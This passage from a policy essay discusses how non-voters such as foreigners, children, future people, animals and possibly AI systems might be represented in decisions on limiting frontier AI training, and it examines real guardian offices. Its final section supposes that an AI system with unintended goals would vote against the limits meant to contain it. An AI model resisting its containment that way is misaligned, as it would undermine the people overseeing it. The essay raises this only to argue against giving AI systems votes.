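| Compensation | A measurable loss much heavier than other people's, which the person could not reasonably avoid or which the state had encouraged | Displaced workers, dependent towns, firms that invested because a law invited them to |
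| Hearing, with reasons and an appeal | A serious effect of any kind | Patients, small and open-source developers, all other investors |

People will disagree most about the first row. Fallon's argument would let courts block the whole limit if someone could reasonably think it violates a fundamental right. Waldron would leave most such disputes to the legislature. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let power rise gradually with a person's stake, so they might object to the fixed categories. Someone who puts property rights first would move investors up a row and compensate them in full, whether or not the state had encouraged them to invest.

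The table does not describe governments well. A government can already avoid new legal duties by refusing to join a treaty, but joining may be the only way to share in the benefits or influence the rules. Also giving every member a veto over lifting the limit would protect countries that fear a new AI race, but it would let any one member stop all the others from lifting it.

Patients are the hardest case. They may lose their lives, which no payment can replace, yet in the table they get only a hearing, while a company with a stranded data centre might receive millions. They get no veto because preventing their loss that way would also remove everyone else's protection. The government may still owe them more than a hearing. It could set aside computation for medical research under the cap and spend at least as much on finding treatments by other means as it pays to investors. Some patients,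 whom nobody could identify, would still die of diseases that a forbidden model might have cured.

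## Representing those who cannot vote

A farmer in Kenya and a six-year-old in Ohio have no vote in an American decision on frontier AI, although it could end or transform their lives. Nor does anyone who will be born in 2090. Unlike a patient who votes on a training limit and loses, none of these people takes part in the decision. Animals also have interests, and some philosophers think AI systems may soon have them. Anyone who wants to include these non-voting stakeholders has to say who may speak for them and with what power.

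### What makes someone a representative

A senator represents her state partly because voters chose her and can remove her. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), called this the formalistic view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* calls its two parts authorisation and accountability. A senator could win every election while neglecting the people who elected her, so Pitkin added that representing people also means acting in their interest and in a way that responds to them.

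A guardian for people born in 2090 fails the formalistic test completely, because they cannot appoint or dismiss her. She might pass half of Pitkin's own test by acting in their interest, if she can work out what it is, but she cannot respond to wishes they have not yet formed.

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that representation is a claim that somebody makes and others may dispute, more than a fact that elections produce. Both sides of the AI debate make such claims. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and campaigners for a ban also say they are protecting humanity. Montanaro (2008), in *Self-Authorized Representatives*, discusses the growing number of people and groups who claim to represent others without formal authority.

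In Saward's *Making Representations*, a claim to represent others gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it. Foreigners and older children can accept or reject such a claim. Future people cannot do so until it is too late, and rivers cannot do so at all, so only other people alive today can contest claims to speak for them.

The argument for giving guardians a formal role anyway runs like this:

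1. Decisions about frontier AI seriously affect stakeholders who have no vote.
2. Other people can know some of those stakeholders' interests well enough to act on them.
3. A law can give someone a duty to act on those interests, and let others challenge or remove her if she fails.
4. Someone who carries out that duty represents the stakeholders, even though they never chose her.
5. Non-voters can therefore have representation in decisions about frontier AI.

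Courts already reason similarly when they appoint a guardian for a baby in a custody case. The usual objection, aimed at the fourth step, is that a guardian is only another advocate. Politicians chosen by voters appoint and pay her, and she may push for policies she would have wanted anyway. There are also bad precedents. Many American colonists rejected British politicians' claim in the 1760s that Parliament "virtually" represented them, and many women rejected James Mill's 1820 argument that they needed no vote because their fathers or husbands shared their interests.

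A legal duty does make some difference, because a guardian who stopped serving the people she represents would be breaking the law, whereas a lobbyist can change clients. But people other than those she represents would decide whether she had broken it, and the second step gets less plausible the less she has in common with those she speaks for. The objection seems decisive against treating a guardian's approval as the consent of future people. It is much weaker against letting her speak, demand information or require a public answer, because none of those powers would let her decide the matter.

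### Foreigners

In treaty negotiations, governments speak for their people. Ekeli (2009), in *Constitutional Experiments*, notes that future generations have no chance to influence a state's policies, while foreigners and their governments have some. That chance is small for a poor country with nothing to bargain with. Governments may also represent their people poorly. Xi Jinping would speak for 1.4 billion people who have never been able to vote him out, and an elected president might drop her citizens' concerns about AI in return for a trade deal.

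Foreigners can also have a right to be consulted. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify the countries at risk and let their public comment. Britain approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant without doing this. The convention's compliance committee found a breach in 2016, and Britain invited comments from abroad the following year. An AI treaty could require notice to every government of any training run above some threshold. The notice would be useful only if it came before the run started, and developers would complain that it revealed their plans.

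A transnational assembly would give foreigners actual votes. The European Parliament shows that this can work, but also that it is hard to agree on how to divide the seats. Malta has six members, about one for every 95,000 people, while Germany has 96, about one for every 870,000. If a world assembly allocated seats strictly by population, India and China would together hold more than a third. China does not hold free national elections, so its government would presumably choose its members. Choosing members by lot, as the Global Assembly on climate did, would avoid some of these problems.

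Congress could adopt a more modest arrangement and give foreign delegates the right to speak when the US House debates an AI limit. The House already has six members from Washington, DC, and the overseas territories who can speak, introduce bills and vote in committee but not on a bill's final passage. Few members would want a Chinese official in the room while they discussed security, but they could hear elected legislators from Kenya or India without much risk.

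### Children

Children will live with the results of an AI decision for longer than anyone else. In the gamble described earlier, a ten-year-old who expects seventy more years would break even only if success added almost eight years to her life, far more than an older voter would need. But a child with a fatal disease might gain more from the gamble than her grandparents would.

*Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) presents arguments for lowering the voting age to 16. Austria did this in 2007, and Markus Wagner and colleagues later found that the youngest voters there chose parties that matched their views about as well as older voters did. That is good evidence that 16-year-olds can vote competently. But lowering the voting age to 16 would give the vote to only about one in nine people now under 18.

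In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents vote on behalf of their children, an idea now called Demeny voting. In the United States this would add about 73 million votes to those of 267 million adults, so parents could cast roughly a fifth of all votes as proxies. Supporters argue that parents already consent to surgery for their children, which is at least as serious as voting. Critics answer that a doctor can go to court if a parent refuses a life-saving operation, but nobody can check whether a secret ballot served the child. People without children would also lose influence. Hungary's governing party considered a version in 2011 but dropped it, and no country appears to use Demeny voting in national elections.

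An official who asks children what they think avoids some of this guesswork. Shipton, in *Children's Commissioner calls for children's rights to be made legally enforceable*, reports that the Welsh commissioner for children has drawn on evidence from more than 36,000 children and young people over three years. She cannot vote for them, but she can respond to what they say, as Pitkin's test requires. Before a referendum on a training limit, a similar official could publish the views of a representative sample of teenagers, so that adults would at least know if they were voting against those views.

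### Seats and delays for future people

Political theorists have proposed several ways to give future people power inside a legislature. In 1996 Andrew Dobson suggested reserving some seats for representatives of future people, elected by members of environmental groups. Ekeli objects that those members would have two votes each while everyone else had one, and that a single movement would decide what posterity wants. The same objections would apply if AI safety groups elected the representatives. Supporters of rapid AI development also say they care about posterity, and some are probably sincere.

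Ekeli's earlier plan gave every voter a second vote to fill about 5% of seats with members of parties devoted to the future. He concedes that voters might not use the second vote for that purpose. Tine Stein proposed a council whose members would serve a single nine-year term and could delay harmful bills. Parliament would elect them, so Ekeli expects them to divide along party lines.

Ekeli came to prefer a rule that creates no new representatives. If at least a third of legislators believe that a bill could seriously harm future people, they may postpone its final passage until after the next election, or force a referendum on it between one and two years later. They must first present a plausible case for the harm. The burden of proof then passes to their opponents, who can ask a constitutional court to reject the delay. The minority cannot block the bill permanently. Ekeli admits that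 future people have not authorised these legislators and cannot hold them to account, but present voters elected them and can vote them out.

Danish legislators have a similar power to force a referendum, and they need no particular reason to use it. In 1963 they used it on four land-use laws, and voters rejected all four. They have not used it since, although it may still encourage governments to compromise.

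Ekeli's rule covers only bills, which leaves a serious gap when it is applied to frontier training. Where the law sets no cap, a company needs no bill to start a larger training run, so the minority would have nothing to delay. If a majority then tried to pass a cap, a third of legislators could delay it until after the next election by arguing that slower medical progress would harm future generations, and companies would go on training in the meantime. Once a cap was in force, another third could delay its repeal, so the rule would protect whichever policy came first.

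Ekeli does not think good-faith disagreement is a problem for his proposal. He gives the example of nuclear power, which one group supports to protect future people from climate change and another opposes to protect them from radioactive waste. A delay gives both sides more time to argue. But the danger from AI could grow during the delay. A legislature could fix this by letting the minority delay only bills that loosen a limit, or by putting an interim limit in force whenever the minority delays a bill to impose one.

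### Four sets of guardians

Wales, Hungary and Israel have all given an official the job of protecting future generations, and New Zealand has appointed guardians for a river.

| Guardian | Main powers | Resources | Decision influenced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh Future Generations Commissioner, created in 2015 | Reviews public bodies, which must reply in public | £1.8 million a year at the peak | Cancelling a motorway in 2019 | Still in place |
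| Hungarian ombudsman for future generations, 2008–11 | Could investigate, go to court and seek to halt harmful projects | A few dozen staff | Opposition to a power plant in the Tokaj wine region | Merged into the general ombudsman's office |
| Israeli commissioner for future generations, created in 2001 | Could comment on bills, join committee debates and demand information | A small office within parliament | None clearly traceable | Ended after one term |
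| Guardians of the Whanganui River, created in 2017 | Speak and act for the river as a legal person | NZ$200,000 a year for 20 years, plus a separate NZ$30 million fund for the river | Planning of a port redevelopment | Still in place |

The Welsh commissioner's best-known success was the cancellation of a planned 14-mile motorway near Newport. Sophie Howe, then commissioner, argued that the road was incompatible with the law on future generations and that the money would do more good in public transport. A public inquiry concluded that the road was in the public interest, but First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled it after the government had spent more than £100 million, according to Emily Price's *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. He later confirmed that the law had been instrumental, but he also cited irreversible damage to protected wetlands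 and might have cancelled the road without Howe. Her case probably helped because Drakeford was open to persuasion, so it isn't evidence that a commissioner could stop a minister who was determined to build.

The Welsh office's strongest power is to formally review a public body, which must publish a response but can reject the recommendations. Howe used the power twice. Her successor, Derek Walker, had not used it by March 2026, when the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee examined the law in *Fit for the Future?* (2026). Walker told the committee that his was the weakest type of commissioner role. The office then had about £1.6 million a year to influence a public sector that spends nearly £30 billion. The committee recommended that the government consider letting commissioners go to court and letting parliament appoint and fund them.

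In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until the government issued national guidance (Stephen Price, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). His concerns were water, energy and local communities, not which AI models companies train. He also cited a poll in which 66% of people in Wales were worried about the centres' use of natural resources. The poll is reasonable evidence of what people in Wales want now, but not of what their great-grandchildren would want.

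The people who deal with him accept his claim to speak for future people more than the wider public does. Future Generations Cymru's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents to the office's own stakeholder survey had a positive impression of the office. The Senedd committee consulted nearly 350 members of the public and found that few knew much about the law, though people liked its aims once somebody explained them.

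The Hungarian and Israeli offices had stronger powers and did not last. Hungary's ombudsman, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, investigated citizens' complaints and opposed a straw-burning power plant near Szerencs, in a World Heritage wine region. The plant was never finished, although it had other opponents and problems. When a new constitution took effect in 2012, a deputy in the general ombudsman's office took over his work with weaker powers. Averchenkova and colleagues report that politicians had found both offices too intrusive. That is probably only part of the explanation in Hungary, because the same reform also abolished the separate ombudsmen for minorities and data protection.

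In Israel, the commissioner could ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which shortly before a deadline amounted to a power to delay the bill. Critics also resented the money the office took from other uses, and the Knesset did not appoint a successor to the first commissioner. Two abolished offices are too few to prove that strong powers lead to abolition. But a guardian who could hold up a training run worth billions of dollars would face wealthier opponents than either of these officials did, so an ordinary majority should not be able to abolish the post.

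In New Zealand, the Whanganui River became a legal person in 2017 as part of the settlement of a long-standing Māori claim. The Crown nominates one of the river's two guardians, and the iwi (tribes) with interests in the river nominate the other. The guardians have a better claim to represent it than most officials would, because many of the people who choose them regard the river as an ancestor and have lived beside it for centuries. The partners rebuilding the port at the river's mouth have involved the guardians and organised the project around values set out in the 2017 act. But the guardians have no veto. The act also left existing rights in place, so a power company can go on diverting water from the headwaters under consents that run until 2039.

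### Animals and ecosystems

From 1992, the Swiss canton of Zurich had a lawyer who represented animals in cruelty cases. In 2010 the lawyer argued in court that an angler had made a pike suffer by taking ten minutes to land it, and lost. That March, about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal for such lawyers in every canton, and Zurich's post ended soon afterwards. The Dutch Party for the Animals has lasted longer. It has held seats in parliament since 2006 because enough human voters accept its claim to speak for animals.

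Wales ran a six-month pilot that put a "Nature Guardian" inside a public body, the National Infrastructure Commission for Wales, to advise it (Business News Wales, *Report Urges Welsh Government to give Nature a Voice in Climate Policy*). A guardian like this could usefully ask where a data centre's water would come from.

A guardian for animals would not know whether to support a limit on frontier AI training. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year. More capable AI might make meat grown from cells cheap enough to replace animal farms, or it might help farmers pack animals in more tightly. A guardian could still insist that somebody study the question before a vote, which is unlikely to happen otherwise.

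### Would future people want a limit?

A guardian for future people seems to have an easier task, because future people would presumably want humanity to survive. But they would also want the cures and wealth that AI might bring, so two honest guardians could agree on every fact and still disagree about a limit.

Suppose that building a powerful system now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that waiting 20 years would cut the risk to 5%. If humanity survives, it will last another 1,000 years. One guardian counts everyone who might live. Building now gives an expected 900 years (90% of 1,000) in which people enjoy the benefits, and waiting gives 931 (95% of 980), so she supports the limit.

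The other guardian wants whoever lives in the future to live well, but she does not think that anyone is harmed by never being born. In her view, extinction would be a catastrophe only for people alive at the time, who have other representatives. She opposes the limit because waiting would deprive people born during the next 20 years of the benefits and still expose them to the remaining 5% risk. She might change her mind if AI could also lead to a permanent dictatorship, because future people would then exist and suffer under it.

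Derek Parfit described a problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that complicates the second guardian's position. A 20-year pause would change where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. After a few generations, almost everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without the pause. Someone born in 2090 could hardly complain that the pause had made them worse off, since they would not exist without it. The guardian therefore has to compare two different populations. Most philosophers accept that she may do this but disagree about how.

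Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting for people from portraying them as something. Both guardians act for future people, but the first portrays them as possible lives that others could prevent, and the second as actual people who will need medicine. A government that appointed a single guardian could determine the verdict by picking someone whose philosophy led to it. It would be safer to appoint several guardians who disagree, have them publish their reasoning before a vote, and give none of them a veto.

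### AI systems

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. Either property might give a system moral status, meaning that its interests would matter for its own sake. They do not claim that any existing system has moral status. They want companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their models and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

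Whether an AI model has feelings is hard to assess because models learn from human writing. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch warns that a model can reproduce the way people talk about feelings whether or not it has any. A model's statements about its own wishes are therefore weak evidence that it has any. Birch proposes that citizens' panels judge which precautions are proportionate, which would give the public a part in this question too.

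A developer is badly placed to speak for its own model. It can train the model to express contentment, or a strong desire for a larger successor, and then report this as the model's view. It also saves money if everyone agrees that the model has no interests. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to interview its models before retiring them and to record their preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on the answers. This is more than most companies have done, and it may be sincere. But if such an interview became evidence in a debate on a training cap, the company conducting it would have billions of dollars at stake in the model's answers.

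An independent guardian with access to the models could reduce this conflict. The guardian could ask whether a planned experiment might cause suffering and, like the Welsh commissioner, require a published reply. The case for such a guardian is that the role would cost little and the number of systems affected could be enormous. The case against is that it may be premature. People might feel sorry for a product with no inner life, and companies could use that sympathy to oppose regulation. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further and would let some AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that these rights, which do not include a vote, would give the systems a reason to cooperate with humans.

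Giving AI systems a vote raises a separate problem, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). A human takes many years to become a voter, but a company could start a million copies of a model in an afternoon. If every copy had a vote, whoever could pay for the most computers would win the election. Giving each model only one vote would not solve the problem, because a developer could train thousands of slightly different models. Shulman and Bostrom think a society of humans and digital minds would probably have to control copying or change how it counts votes.

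Supporters of political rights for AI have a serious argument. If some systems turn out to be persons, a limit could determine how humans treat them and whether others like them ever exist. The all-affected principle would then give them a claim to a say, and people with power have often told excluded groups to wait. Eric Schwitzgebel has described a dilemma in which denying full rights to systems that might be persons risks a terrible wrong, while granting those rights to systems that are not persons risks sacrificing real human interests for nothing.

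The case against giving AI systems a vote is stronger when the vote is about limits on AI. The limits exist because developers may fail to give a system the goals they intended. A system with the wrong goals would have strong reason to vote against the limits, so its vote would be least trustworthy on this subject. A guardian can argue for a system's welfare without giving it any control over the rules meant to contain it. A government can also dismiss a guardian if the arrangement goes badly, whereas a country that regretted giving AI systems the vote might need their votes to take it away.
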